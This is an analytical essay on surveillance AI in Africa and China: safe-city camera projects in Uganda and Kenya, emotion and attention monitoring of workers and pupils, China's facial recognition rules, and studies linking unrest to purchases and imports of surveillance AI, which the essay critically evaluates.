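After a series of murders in and around Kampala in 2017, Uganda's president ordered cameras for highways, towns and cities across the country. Installation in Kampala started in July 2018, and the killings of a member of parliament and a senior police officer made the project more urgent, according to Unwanted Witness' *Surveillance State Parliament Endorses Unregulated Surveillance*. The police monitor the cameras.

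Uganda's parliament was the obvious body to set limits on the president's order, but Unwanted Witness, a Ugandan campaign group, accuses it of endorsing the surveillance without regulating it. In 2023 the government went further and launched a system that can track every vehicle in the country in real time. The government said it aimed to reduce car theft and make roads safer, but the system could also track people driving to opposition meetings. Human Rights Watch objected that it endangers privacy and free association, as JURIST's *HRW* (2023) reports.

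According to Wakabi, the authorities have targeted Bobi Wine's supporters for arrest and continue to identify and monitor activists and opposition leaders after protests end. Basimanyane (2025), in *The peril of digital privacy and free speech in Uganda*, also concludes that the government uses surveillance equipment against activists and opposition members. But outsiders can seldom show whether a particular arrest began with a face match, a phone record or an informer.

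A more serious claim, that Huawei helped the state break into Wine's private messages, is still an allegation. According to an Unwanted Witness report described by Ugandan journalist Kisakye, hacking with Huawei's help gave the state access to Wine's WhatsApp and Skype accounts in 2018 and led to mass arrests before and after the 2021 elections. The Wall Street Journal had published the hacking allegation in 2019. Huawei called it unfounded and said the company had never engaged in hacking.

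The arrests of Wine's supporters are better evidence of the risks of a safe city system than the phone hacking, because the police used the cameras in those arrests. Even if Huawei's technicians helped with the hacking, breaking into a phone is different from selling cameras and would not show how the police used them. Connecting messages read in 2018 with arrests around the 2021 election would also require more evidence.

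### Kenya

Kenya's government could also cite a threat when it bought its system. Africa China Reporting describes a young Nairobi police officer who had watched an attack live on television and was determined to prevent another. Huawei and Safaricom, the country's largest phone company, installed more than 1,800 cameras in central Nairobi. The cameras send live video to a control centre at police headquarters so that officers can send help quickly.

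The two companies were also responsible for operating and maintaining the system, according to EPIC's *The Rise of Chinese Surveillance Technology in Africa (part 4 of 6)*. A Kenyan who wanted to know what had happened to a recording of their face might therefore have to ask the police, a Chinese vendor and their phone company.

Kenya's courts can stop a surveillance project. They paused Huduma Namba, a national identity scheme, because no working law protected the biometric data and the scheme could have shut marginalised groups out of services. EPIC's *The Rise of Chinese Surveillance Technology in Africa (part 5 of 6)* recounts that the court also ordered the government to assess the risks, and that the government appealed. The ruling did not cover surveillance cameras, which raise many of the same concerns. One likely reason is that people have to enrol in an identity scheme, so they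 know about it and can challenge it, whereas cameras film people without enrolling them.

CMS reports that the authorities used surveillance to monitor activists during the protests of 2024 and 2025, and that several activists were later abducted. If the monitoring helped the abductors find them, it contributed to a far more serious harm than a wrongful stop. But the order of events doesn't prove that it helped, and "surveillance" could mean cameras, phone tracking or reading social media. If the police kept the control centre's search logs, an investigator with access to them could check whether anyone had searched for the abducted activists.

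### Do the cameras reduce crime?

Governments have a reasonable case for trying cameras. Control-room staff may spot an attack sooner, and footage can help identify a killer when witnesses are afraid to speak. Roberts accepts that surveillance of terrorists and the most serious criminals can be justified, but he objects to watching everyone else to find them.

The 2026 study found "no compelling evidence" that the systems had reduced terrorism or serious crime in any of the 11 countries. It also found few prosecutions that relied on the footage. These findings don't prove that the cameras are ineffective. Detectives may use a recording to find a suspect and then build the case on a confession or a witness, and a robbery that a camera deterred will never appear in court records. But after five to ten years of operation and about $2 billion in spending, it is reasonable to expect these governments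 to produce the data their police hold that could show a benefit.

Some of the researchers' other arguments are weaker. IPS describes Zambia and Senegal as having no terrorist threat or serious crime challenges, whereas Wakabi says only that the terrorist threat there is relatively low, which is easier to defend. In Mozambique, cameras are in areas with strong opposition support. This could be deliberate targeting, but a crime map would help rule out an innocent explanation. IPS reported that government critics in Zimbabwe fear facial recognition is used to target them. A month later, Wakabi said outright that Zimbabwe was using it to suppress dissent.

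EPIC points out that reported crime in Kenya rose in 2017 and 2018, when the Nairobi cameras were already running. Crime might have risen more without them, or people might have reported a larger share of it, so the totals alone can't establish whether the cameras reduced crime.

A sound test would compare similar districts with and without cameras, before and after installation. If annual robberies fell from 1,000 to 800 in the districts with cameras and from 1,000 to 850 in the others, the police could truthfully announce a 20% drop, but 15 points of it would probably have happened anyway. The remaining 5 points, or about 50 robberies, could be attributed to the cameras.

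The comparison would be misleading if the police had put the cameras wherever crime had just peaked, because crime in those places would probably have fallen anyway. A country that is just starting to install cameras, such as Guinea with its 324 sites, could avoid this problem by choosing at random which sites get them first. Researchers would also need to check whether robbers had moved a few streets away, and to survey residents, since many victims never go to the police.

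A trial comparing recognition software with ordinary cameras would show what the more intrusive recognition software adds. Most of the benefit might come from seeing a fight and sending a patrol, which doesn't require identifying anyone. The trial could also count wrongful stops and compare the results with what street lighting or extra officers would achieve for the same money.

Terrorist attacks are too rare for this method, because a city that has one every few years could go a decade without another by luck. Governments would instead need to let an independent reviewer with security clearance examine individual plots and judge whether the cameras helped. None of this is technically difficult, but the operator would have to share its records with someone who might conclude that the system was a waste of money.

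### Sellers from other countries

Chinese companies dominate the African market for street cameras. South Korean and Russian companies also supplied three of the 11 countries each, according to Ozibo, and companies from the United States, Israel, France, Spain, Iran and Japan each supplied one. Egypt has a safe city package from the American company Honeywell.

Western companies have a larger share of other kinds of surveillance. In their 2023 study, Roberts and colleagues examined phone and internet interception, social media monitoring and biometric identity systems as well as street cameras. They estimated that Nigeria, Ghana, Morocco, Malawi and Zambia together spent at least $1 billion a year. Nigeria alone spent at least $2.7 billion between 2013 and 2022, and its suppliers included American, British, European and Israeli companies. The Nigerian figure is far higher than the $470 million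 in the 2026 study because it covers many more kinds of technology.

The researchers found that American and British companies lead in social media surveillance, while Germany, Italy and Israel are the major exporters of software for hacking phones. American and European companies used to dominate phone and internet interception, but are losing that market to Huawei and ZTE. A government that wanted to follow an opposition politician could buy street cameras from China and phone-hacking software from Europe.

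Gagliardone (2020), in *The Impact of Chinese Tech Provision on Civil Liberties in Africa*, accepts that Chinese-supplied systems have been abused but argues that some of the alarm rests on assumptions about China. Governments buy these systems from a range of suppliers, which supports his argument. Replacing Huawei with an American vendor would change who could exploit a hidden weakness in the equipment, which may matter a great deal to a defence ministry, but it would do little for a protester if the same police force kept the same watchlist and nobody could inspect it.

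Exporting countries could refuse to license a sale. Many of the main arms exporters belong to the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement on exports of weapons and of technology with both civilian and military uses. In her foreword to the book by Roberts and Mare, the surveillance scholar Jane Duncan explains that the arrangement is voluntary and does not require members to consider human rights. Exporting governments are also reluctant to restrict a profitable trade, and the people who will be watched can't vote those governments out.

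## Are companies held to account where the state is not?

The companies that build surveillance systems for governments also sell them to employers, schools and shops. In theory, a private operator is easier to hold to account than a police force. Customers can leave, staff can resign or strike, and a regulator can fine a shop without challenging the government. But these checks work only if people know about the system and have an alternative.

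### Why people rarely refuse

A call-centre agent in Manila who doesn't want software to score her voice would probably have to give up her job. Rest of World reported in 2024 that 1.84 million Filipinos work in outsourced services such as call centres, in a country with the second-highest unemployment rate in Southeast Asia. Mylene Cabalona, who leads the workers' association BIEN, describes the industry as non-unionised. In Context's *Lacking job security, Filipino call centre workers face AI threat*, she said that companies summarily dismiss agents when a client finds them unproductive. BIEN has about 4,000 members, or roughly one in every 460 workers in the industry.

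Pupils and parents depend on a school in a similar way. A parent who receives a consent form from a teacher may worry that refusing will count against the child, and some schools don't send a form at all. Customers who object to a camera in a shop can leave, but only if they know it is there. They have less choice if they have already paid or nobody else provides the service, as on the São Paulo metro line whose advertising screens read passengers' expressions. A company can also put a consent clause in an employment contract or the terms of a season ticket, which people accept because they want the job or the ticket.

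### Free equipment for schools

In 2019, pupils at a primary school in Jinhua, in eastern China, wore headbands that measured electrical signals from the brain and turned them into an attention score. A former pupil who had invested in the maker, BrainCo, had donated 50 of them. According to Quartz, a classroom screen showed the scores as flying rockets. Like emotion-detection AI, the headbands infer a state of mind from a bodily signal, and they have similar weaknesses. Sweat or blinking can disturb the readings outside a clinic (beijingkids, 2019).

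The public reacted quickly after The Wall Street Journal reported on the school. People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, wrote that more interesting lessons would be better than close monitoring, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese primary school stops using headbands to study pupils' concentration levels*. On 31 October, local authorities ordered the school to stop the trial, and a hashtag about the suspension drew more than 77 million views within days. BrainCo said that teachers saw only class averages, which is hard to reconcile with the rockets. Its founder said parents had signed an agreement, and a district official said they had not objected. If so, the parents' consent protected nobody, and the trial ended because strangers and a party newspaper objected.

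Hanwang Education was testing classroom cameras in seven schools with about 31,000 pupils. Sixth Tone's *Camera Above the Classroom* describes a camera that photographed the whole class once a second. Software identified each face, sorted the pupil's behaviour into categories such as listening or sleeping, and produced a weekly score for teachers and parents. At Niulanshan First Secondary School in Beijing, one pupil learned of the system from a photograph on social media. Hanwang's general manager said schools couldn't use the system without pupils' consent, but a company technician said Hanwang only suggested that schools ask for it, and that informing pupils was the school's job. A teacher said the school would tell parents "when it's time to do so", because it wanted to avoid obstruction.

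Niulanshan's principal did not think the system was very useful. He had accepted it because Hanwang's manager was a former pupil and the school didn't have to pay, since government incentives covered the installation costs. Free equipment weakens budget scrutiny at a school much as a foreign loan does at a ministry. A school paying 30,000 yuan (about $4,500) per classroom would probably have had to justify the cameras to someone.

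Chinese policy has since moved further towards monitoring pupils. In May 2025 the education ministry published a white paper that promotes using big data to monitor pupils' studies and daily lives. Alibaba Cloud published its own a month later. According to ChinaTalk's *China's AI Education Experiment*, the company praised a Beijing primary school that analyses pupils' emotional states and a Chengdu school whose cameras record expressions to estimate attention. It also praised a Wuhan school that had screened more than 800 pupils and identified 15 with unhealthy emotional fluctuations and 3 with serious psychological problems. These counts don't show how many of the 18 needed help, or how many troubled pupils the software missed. ChinaTalk sees a good deal of propaganda in such descriptions and notes that the ministry's white papers impose no legal duties and provide no money.

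Nobody seems to have reliable figures on how many Chinese schools have installed AI cameras. The Bangkok Post's *China installing AI cameras in classrooms to analyse children's behaviour* reports that China has set up 469 smart classrooms since October 2025 and that 68% of secondary schools have begun installing the cameras, but warns that official documents don't confirm the 68% figure. The two numbers are hard to reconcile because China has tens of thousands of secondary schools. The cameras described in the article record attendance and how often pupils look up, which falls short of detecting their emotions.

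### Cheerfulness as a condition of work

In late 2020, a Chinese subsidiary of the Japanese camera maker Canon installed cameras that let employees into the office only if they smiled. The same cameras handled room bookings and printing (Newshub, 2021). "Smiley face access control" was one of five modules in a product Canon saw as suitable for corporate offices, according to Digital Camera World's *Smile for the camera!*. A spokesperson said that people were mostly too shy to smile but kept smiling once they were used to it. iDrop News' *Happy Now?* quotes an employee in China who complained online that companies were manipulating "our emotions" as well as workers' time. It is unclear how many people had to use the cameras, or what happened to anyone who wouldn't smile.

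The dispute over whether faces reveal feelings hardly matters here, because the door opens for a forced smile as well as a sincere one, and the employer gets a cheerful-looking office either way.

Call-centre agents have to keep up a similar performance for a whole shift. Renzo Bahala, a 21-year-old agent at Concentrix, which employs about 100,000 people in the Philippines, told Rest of World that a program scores him on his tone, his pitch, the mood of the call and his use of positive language. He gets a demerit if he stutters. If his scores are continually low, he could lose his incentives or his job, though his base pay is fixed. At his previous call centre, people checked a random sample of calls, so an occasional mistake might go unnoticed. Now the software checks every call, and Bahala steers customers towards words that score well, such as "perfect" and "great". Agents found a related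 AI assistant helpful for looking up customers' records. Concentrix did not respond to Rest of World's requests for comment.

Managers sometimes double-check the software's assessments, but this may be getting rarer. Ivan Peregrina, who used to review agents' calls at a Philippine call centre, told Hiru News that AI had replaced more than 70 quality analysts, including him. Non-disclosure agreements also make it risky for agents to describe the scoring to journalists.

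An American hospitality business asked the Philippines' privacy regulator, the National Privacy Commission, about using software to analyse the sentiment of its Philippine agents' calls and emails, score the agents and rank them against each other. In *Advisory Opinion No. 2024-005* (2024), the commission accepted that improving service was a "legitimate interest", a legal basis that does not require consent. It told the business to inform employees beforehand and use the data only for the purposes the company had declared.

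Employees may object, but the company's own privacy team weighs their objections against the company's interests. The commission confirmed that the company makes this decision, though it must be able to prove that it has a lawful reason to continue. Philippine rules allow the processing if it is "necessary or desirable" in an employment relationship, which an employer can nearly always argue. The commission has ruled on complaints in other cases, so an agent might still get an independent decision, but she would first have to challenge her employer. The opinion does not address whether the software can tell a warm voice from a cold one.

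Most evidence from India comes from companies with something to sell. The consultancy Deloitte describes a project for one of the country's largest e-commerce firms, which has more than 4,000 customer service workers and handles 400,000 calls a month. The software looked for displeased callers and checked how well agents kept to the script. SHRM's *How Real-Time Sentiment Analysis Shifts the HR Landscape* (June 2026) promoted continuous analysis of staff sentiment to Indian employers. This shows what advisers are telling employers, but not how many employers have bought such analysis.

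### A season ticket to the safari park

China has gone further than the Philippines in limiting what companies may do with faces. In April 2019 a law professor, Guo Bing, bought an annual pass to Hangzhou Safari Park for 1,360 yuan ($207) and entered with his fingerprint. Six months later the park told pass holders they would need to use facial recognition, according to CGTN's *Chinese court finds for plaintiff in first facial recognition lawsuit* (2020). Guo refused and sued the park.

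Guo won in November 2020, and an appeal court upheld the judgment in April 2021. The park had to delete his facial data and fingerprints. It also had to pay him 1,038 yuan for breach of contract, according to *Court upholds ruling in facial recognition case* (Ma, 2021). But the court did not examine whether the park could keep refusing people who would not provide facial data, according to *China's first facial-recognition lawsuit comes to an end* (Shen, 2021). Guo told a seminar that a verdict that only ordered his data deleted was "basically a waste of paper", Sixth Tone reported. Because the case was a contract dispute between a customer and a business, it placed no limits on the police.

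### Shops on state television

On 15 March 2021 China's state broadcaster, CCTV, devoted part of its annual consumer rights show to shops that secretly captured customers' faces. It named a BMW dealership, a Max Mara shop and Kohler, an American bathroom fittings company that had cameras in hundreds of Chinese stores. The software could read age, gender and "even mood", according to *Consumer gala exposes privacy violators* (Wang, 2021). The camera supplier Ovopark admitted it had "hundreds of millions" of items of face data. Kohler said it had only counted visitors and had not stored or analysed anything.

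Kohler arranged for stores to take the cameras down overnight. KEYT's *China is raising the alarm over corporate surveillance* reports that within two days prosecutors had announced an investigation of Ovopark, and regulators in three cities had said they would look into the companies. Few regulators anywhere act that quickly. The programme did not mention the state's own cameras. At least one viewer noticed, and asked on social media whether people had forgotten that even their apartment buildings required facial recognition.

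### What companies must now do

China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, classes facial data as sensitive, so a company that relies on consent to process it must get separate consent for that use. Cameras in public places must serve public security, and an operator needs separate consent to use the images for anything else. A company that breaks the law can be fined up to 50 million yuan or 5% of its annual turnover.

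The law also binds state bodies, but much more loosely. They can process data without consent when their legal duties require it, and they don't have to tell people if telling them would obstruct those duties. When a state body breaks the rules, its superiors can order it to correct itself.

The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for the Security Management of Facial Recognition Technology Applications* (2025) took effect on 1 June 2025 and settle much of what the Hangzhou court had left open. A company cannot make facial recognition the only way to verify identity if another method can do the same job. It must offer a convenient alternative to anyone who refuses facial recognition. So Guo could now ask to enter the park without it.

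Companies must also assess the risks in advance, get a parent's consent when they rely on consent for a child under 14, and normally keep facial data on the device that collected it. A company that stores the faces of 100,000 people must register with the authorities. Anyone can complain about unlawful use, and the department that receives the complaint must tell them the outcome. Regulators have enforced rules on facial data at least occasionally. In 2025 a district authority in Chongqing penalised a company for illegally collecting such data, according to Bird & Bird's *China Cybersecurity and Data Protection* (2025).

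The measures have large gaps. They exempt research and the training of algorithms, and other laws can override several of the duties. They define facial recognition as technology that distinguishes one person's identity from another's, so a camera that reads only mood seems to fall outside them. The privacy law might still apply if the images could identify someone. By contrast, the European Union bans AI that infers emotions at work and in education except for medical or safety reasons, as Uguz notes. The regulators had softened their 2023 draft, partly to avoid "excessive regulatory restraints", according to Baker McKenzie's *New rules issued to further regulate application of face recognition technology* (2025).

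The measures do not expressly exempt the police, but the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, jointly issued the measures and helps enforce them. The consent rules apply only to operators that rely on consent, which the police seldom need to do. The measures also encourage companies to check faces against the national population database. That would reduce the number of firms storing people's facial data, but it could give the state a record of where people have identified themselves.

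### What the police can take

Separate rules make many private operators part of police surveillance. The State Council's *Regulations on the Management of the Public Security Video Imaging Information System* (2025), in force since 1 April 2025, cover cameras that protect public security in places such as shopping centres, schools, hospitals and stations. The organisation that runs the place builds the system to official standards, and government departments guide where the main cameras go. Within 30 days of switching the system on, the organisation must give the local police its details, including the number, type and location of the cameras.

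The organisation must also keep the footage for at least 30 days, during which the police can ask for it. Privacy rules usually limit how long an operator may keep data, but these rules require deletion only after the minimum period, once the footage has served its purpose. Nobody may remove these cameras without authorisation, so a shopping centre could not take down its security cameras overnight after a scandal, the way Kohler took down its own.

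The regulations do limit state access. Police and other state bodies may retrieve footage only within their legal powers and no more of it than their duties require. The operator must log who took what, and why. Anyone may report a police officer who abuses the system. However, the regulations rely on internal supervision, leaving superiors or "relevant departments" to correct the police. They don't require a court warrant or give an independent body the power to inspect police searches.

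### Protection or discipline?

On an optimistic reading, these rules give people real protection from companies, and that protection could later extend to the state. It has certainly grown since 2019, when Guo had to rely on breach of contract, because a visitor today can cite a national rule. Public complaints also get results. Shazeda Ahmed, who co-wrote ARTICLE 19's study of the Chinese market, told Costigan (2021), in *AI-based emotion recognition tech*, that complaints had led the Hangzhou middle school to suspend emotion recognition. The written limits on police retrieval could become useful if a court were ever willing to apply them.

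On a more sceptical reading, the state disciplines companies while keeping its own access to their cameras. Willy Lam, a political scientist in Hong Kong, said Beijing may consider it responsible to stop companies from amassing facial data, but he also saw the television exposure as a reminder that businesses must obey the government. Events in schools support this reading, since officials seem to have objected to an embarrassing trial more than to monitoring itself. Local officials ordered a school to stop using headbands after a public outcry in 2019, but six years later the education ministry was promoting the monitoring of pupils.

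Both readings are partly right. People did gain real protection against companies, as cameras came down and customers won a right to an alternative. But Guo's lawsuit, the television exposure and the penalty in Chongqing all targeted companies, so they are weak evidence of whether the protection will extend to the police. Jeff Ding, a researcher whom Costigan interviewed, distinguishes between protection against abuse by companies and civil rights against government surveillance, and a country can develop one for years without the other. A published ruling that a police force had unlawfully taken footage from a shopping centre would support the optimistic reading much better than another fine for a shop.

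### Whose camera is it?

Responsibility is hard to assign even when only companies are involved. BMW said that the dealers exposed by the state broadcaster CCTV were independent businesses it did not control, according to ClickOnDetroit (2021). Hanwang left it to schools to inform pupils. In a call centre, a foreign client may demand automation, a software company may supply the agent's score and the local employer may dismiss the agent, so each can truthfully say that someone else made part of the decision.

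The problem gets worse when the police are involved. Suppose the hospital where the cleaner works is in China, and police stop her after searching its footage. The hospital can say that the government made it install the cameras and that the police chose whom to look for. The police can say that the hospital runs the system and is responsible for the quality of the pictures. If a contractor maintains the cameras, the hospital can also blame the contractor, although the regulations require the hospital to supervise any company that runs the system on its behalf.

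Closer technical links could make it even harder to see who did what. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Technical requirements for video and image information sharing and exchanging network* (2025), a national standard in force since May 2026, specifies how public security video networks exchange footage. The standard is only recommended, so it doesn't show how many hospitals or shopping centres have connected their cameras.

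The regulations are fairly clear that the hospital answers to the police for its cameras and the police answer to their superiors for their searches. But the cleaner has no independent body to turn to that could examine both. With the hospital's permission, she may view footage of herself to protect her life, health or property, but a recording of her walking down a corridor won't explain why the police were looking for her. The hospital's log might, since it should include the name of the officer who took the footage and the reason for taking it. The regulations do not expressly allow her to see the log, and the hospital has little incentive to show her a record that could embarrass the police who inspect its cameras.

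## Does weak accountability lead to more surveillance AI?

Uganda and Kenya show what operators can do when few outsiders can question them. They can't show that weak accountability makes a government more likely to buy surveillance AI, because researchers studied both countries only after they had bought it. Testing that would also require studying governments that bought nothing and democracies that bought a lot. The test would need to consider whether surveillance AI itself weakens accountability, since a government may be harder to hold accountable when its police can identify protesters.

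### Which governments have it

A simple count of countries goes against the idea that weak accountability leads to more surveillance AI. For *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance*, published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, Feldstein (2019) searched news reports, company documents and other public sources on 176 countries. He found AI surveillance in 75 of them, including 51% of advanced democracies, 41% of weaker democracies, 41% of autocracies that hold elections, and 37% of closed autocracies. In *The Global Struggle over AI Surveillance*, Feldstein (2022) put the total at 97 countries and classed 52 of them as liberal or electoral democracies.

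Money seems to matter more than the type of regime. Of the 50 countries with the largest military budgets, 40 had AI surveillance in 2019, compared with 35 of the other 126 (about 28%). A country with a large budget and a large security sector can afford the equipment and has agencies that want it, whether or not it holds free elections.

However, the Carnegie index records whether a country has such a system but not how extensive it is. France, where Huawei gave the town of Valenciennes a showcase system in 2017, therefore counts the same as China. The index may also miss some autocracies because of secrecy. Feldstein left out Azerbaijan, Belarus and Turkmenistan, among others, because he could not verify signs of AI surveillance there.

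Feldstein argues that the quality of a country's governance determines whether its government will use surveillance AI for repression. That is plausible, but his index can't test the claim because it doesn't separate lawful uses from unlawful ones.

### Unrest and police purchases in China

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) examines why police buy these systems in a single country, China. The four economists argue that autocracy and AI can strengthen each other. Unrest leads the police to buy facial recognition, the software reduces later unrest, and the contracts help the companies develop more products.

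The researchers took 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020 from GDELT, a database that uses software to extract events from news reports. The episodes were protests, political demands and threats, such as boycott threats. The researchers then searched 2,997,105 government procurement contracts for those with facial recognition companies and found 28,023 from the police and other public security bodies. In a 2018 contract, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that would cover at least 30 million people.

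The researchers compared each prefecture, the level of government below a province, with itself from quarter to quarter. When unrest rose by one standard deviation (18.5 episodes), police purchases of facial recognition rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. That is about 0.7 extra contracts, compared with an average of 1.7 per quarter. An increase of 18.5 episodes is large, since the average prefecture had only 2.4 a quarter. Purchases were barely higher just before the unrest, jumped in the quarter after it and then fell back, which suggests that the police were reacting to it. They also bought more high-resolution cameras.

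The link between unrest and purchases could still be a coincidence. A city in economic decline might have more protests and also, for unrelated reasons, a new police chief who likes technology. So the researchers looked for unrest that depended on the weather, which the police don't control. They took 18 measurements, including rain, wind and visibility, from the weather station nearest each prefecture and used a statistical procedure to choose the combinations that best predicted unrest. Many of these combined local weather with unrest elsewhere in China on the same day, because bad weather can prevent a protest only if people were planning one. The researchers then estimated how purchases responded to the predicted part of the unrest.

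This method raised the estimated effect on purchases to between 0.35 and 0.38 standard deviations. But it splits the data at random, and when the researchers repeated it with 100 different starting points, the median estimate was 0.24, close to the result of the simple comparison. We can therefore be more confident that unrest increases purchases than about the size of the increase.

The method would also fail if the weather affected police purchases in some other way, for example if a flood emptied the local budget. But the results changed little when the researchers allowed for local income and government revenue. They also found that weather without unrest elsewhere did not predict purchases.

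The Chinese data can't show whether weak accountability was the reason, because every prefecture answers to the same party and accountability hardly varies among them. The study shows how police with weak accountability respond to unrest, but more accountable police might do the same. According to Feldstein, police in Baltimore used facial recognition to monitor and arrest protesters during riots.

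### Does the software reduce later unrest?

Comparing prefectures that have a lot of facial recognition with those that have little would be misleading, because the police buy it where they expect trouble. Beraja and colleagues instead asked whether weather that usually brings people onto the streets has less effect where the police already own more of the software. Without the control variables, their model is:

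unrest = a × weather + b × AI stock + c × (weather × AI stock)

"Weather" means the amount of unrest that the weather predicts, and "AI stock" means all the AI the local police had bought by the previous quarter. Both are in standard deviations from their averages. A one-unit rise in "weather" changes unrest by a + c × AI stock. The researchers estimated a at 0.92 and c at −0.23, so unrest rises by 0.92 where the police own an average amount of facial recognition, and by 0.92 − 0.23 = 0.69, a quarter less, where they own one standard deviation more.

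A one-standard-deviation increase in facial recognition and high-resolution cameras, taken together, cut the effect of weather on unrest by more than half. Cameras alone did not suppress unrest. This suggests that the police gain more from knowing who was at a protest than from having footage of it.

The main threat to this result is that the police choose how much AI to buy, so forces with more facial recognition may also have more informants or visit more activists at home, and these could be what reduces unrest. The researchers tested several such explanations. Facial recognition bought by banks, hospitals and schools made no clear difference to unrest, and neither did a prefecture's past unrest or its leaders' chances of promotion. Allowing for police hiring barely changed the result. These tests make the software a more likely cause, but they don't cover informants or home visits. The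 statistical evidence is also fairly thin, because c is not significant at the usual 5% level in two of the four versions of the model.

Another possibility is that police forces that buy more AI also get better at keeping protests out of the press, so recorded unrest falls even if people protest as often as before. The researchers reply that Chinese censors have generally not targeted news of local unrest, and that they got similar results for protests, demands and threats, which differ in how sensitive they are. That is a reasonable answer for the years they studied, but it holds only if censors did not become stricter in the places where the police were buying AI.

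Even if the software did reduce unrest, the study doesn't show how the police used it. They may have detained organisers, warned people in advance or simply relied on fear. As Beraja and colleagues note, the political scientist Sheena Greitens wrote in 2020 that one of the most important open questions about surveillance AI was whether it increases repression. Counting protests answers only part of that question. Beraja and colleagues also say they don't think AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

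### From police contracts to exports

*AI-tocracy* also tracks companies before and after their first police contract in a prefecture that had just had an above-median amount of unrest. Two years after the contract, such a company had produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6%. About five of the ten were for commercial customers. The companies had not been growing unusually fast beforehand, and those that won contracts from other public bodies in places with similar unrest gained less. One likely reason is that police contracts gave companies access to large amounts of data, such as street video, to train their software on.

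Firms whose first contract came from the police were also 3.2 to 3.9 percentage points more likely to start exporting than firms whose first contract came from another public body. That roughly tripled their chances, but exporting was very rare to begin with, and the researchers found only 176 export deals among 7,837 companies. The number of products is also a poor measure of their quality, and the researchers accept that most were small improvements. Still, these results suggest that a protest in a Chinese city can eventually help improve the software that foreign police forces buy.

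### What "more likely to import" means

After studying China's police, Beraja, Kao and colleagues examined the country's foreign customers in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*. The 2025 version covers 1,636 deals made between 2008 and 2021, with 36 exporting countries and 136 importing countries. China made 250 of the export deals and the United States made 215.

The researchers divided importers by their Polity score, a widely used rating of political systems that runs from −10 to 10. They classed countries scoring at least 7 as mature democracies and grouped the rest as autocracies and weak democracies. The second group buys less surveillance AI than the first, although the researchers' description of it as "more likely to import surveillance AI" sounds as though it buys more. The table gives the average number of deals per country among the 100 largest economies.

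| Exporter | Strong democracies | Weak democracies and autocracies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All countries | 18.2 | 8.5 |
| China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |

The claim rests on a comparison between surveillance AI and other advanced technologies, such as robotics and genomics. The researchers recorded whether each pair of countries traded in each technology at all. After allowing for the size of the two economies and the distance between them, autocracies and weak democracies were 3.8 percentage points less likely than mature democracies to import one of the other technologies from a given exporter. For surveillance AI, the gap was 3.3 points smaller, leaving a difference of about 0.5 points.

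"More likely" therefore means that these countries lag behind in most advanced technologies but hardly at all in surveillance AI. This is evidence that weakly accountable governments favour surveillance AI over other advanced technologies, but not that they end up with more surveillance than other countries.

Autocracies and weak democracies were about 22 percentage points more likely than comparable mature democracies to have bought surveillance AI from China. The plausible range is wide, from 2 to 42 points, but Beraja and colleagues found no such pattern in American exports or in China's exports of other advanced technologies. In the first version, published in 2023, they claimed a pattern only for imports from China, and that is still the better-supported claim.

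American companies' bans on some sales can't explain why China's exports lean towards autocracies and weak democracies, because the pattern existed before the bans. Of the 23 American firms in the data, IBM, Microsoft and Google had announced such bans, the first in 2018. In deals made before 2018, China's exports already leaned towards these countries by about 17 points, while American exports leaned even more strongly towards mature democracies.

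### Buying in a year of unrest

If governments buy surveillance AI to control people, they should buy more of it when people protest. Beraja and colleagues found that when unrest in an autocracy or weak democracy rose by one standard deviation, the chance that it made a surveillance AI deal with China that year rose by 7 to 10 percentage points. They saw no such rise in mature democracies. They also saw none in imports of American surveillance AI or of other advanced technologies from China. Imports of Chinese surveillance AI did not rise in the years before the unrest.

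This is the best evidence that accountability makes a difference, because it compares regimes as well as years. A government that expects awkward questions from parliament or the courts may hesitate to buy cameras just after a wave of protests. But a mature democracy might also buy its equipment from domestic companies, and the trade data would not include those purchases. The timing is also fairly rough, because the data are annual and a deal in January counts as a response to protests in December.

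The same study found that, among 46 autocracies and weak democracies, election quality fell further between the mid-2000s and about 2020 in countries that imported more Chinese surveillance AI in years of high unrest. The researchers judged election quality by factors such as whether the opposition could run without harassment and whether the media were biased.

The imports may not have caused the decline in election quality. A president who wants to stay in office might jail opponents, take over a television station and buy facial recognition, all in the same year. Elections would then get worse even if the facial recognition had no effect. Beraja and colleagues also say that the imports and the decline could be "joint outcomes" of a move towards greater political control. They still found a decline when they looked only at the two years after an import, which helps to establish the order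 of events but doesn't rule out a common cause.

Two other results support this cautious reading. Imports of surveillance AI from the United States in years of unrest were associated with a similar decline, although the estimate is less certain, so nothing specific to Chinese technology seems to explain the decline. Imports of Chinese weapons also rose in years of unrest, as one would expect if governments were buying several tools of control at once.

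The researchers also asked which countries later became full democracies. Only 1 of the 21 that had imported an above-median amount of Chinese surveillance AI during unrest did so, compared with 5 of the other 23. Even if imports had no effect, a gap at least this unlikely would occur by chance almost one time in five. The researchers warn that the sample is small.

### Announcements and regime scores

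Both the Carnegie index and the trade study depend heavily on what companies and journalists choose to publish. Feldstein warns that Huawei has an incentive to advertise new products, whereas other companies keep documents private. Many governments also hide their systems. Feldstein had one full-time researcher and some volunteers to cover 176 countries.

Beraja and colleagues began with the 1,300 sources in Feldstein's bibliography and confirmed that 313 described real deals. They then searched for deals by every company mentioned there and by 2,878 others from a financial database. To check their software, they read all 206 sources about Google that it had rejected and found only two deals it had missed. This is a good test of how the software reads announcements, but it can't detect deals that nobody announced. They also repeated their comparisons without American exporters, in case those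 companies hide sales to autocracies, and got very similar results.

Secrecy among buyers may be a bigger problem for the study than secrecy among sellers. Purchases are probably easier to trace in countries with a free press and open procurement, which would inflate the figure of 18.2 deals for strong democracies relative to the 8.5 for other countries. If so, the study would understate demand from weakly accountable governments.

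Counting deals also doesn't measure how much surveillance a country carries out. The data include sales to private companies, partly because those companies often supply governments. They exclude what a country buys from its own firms, so China appears only as an importer, even though its police signed 28,023 contracts with facial recognition companies in a few years. And the announcement of a deal doesn't show that the system was ever used.

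Regime scores are a crude measure of accountability. A Polity score describes a whole political system, but accountability can differ from one operator to the next. Kenya's courts paused a national identity scheme and Morocco's data regulator paused facial recognition, but neither decision would change the country's score much. The United States can hold competitive elections while local police search a number-plate database for immigrants. The researchers also group together every country below 7, which treats a flawed democracy with working courts the same as a dictatorship.

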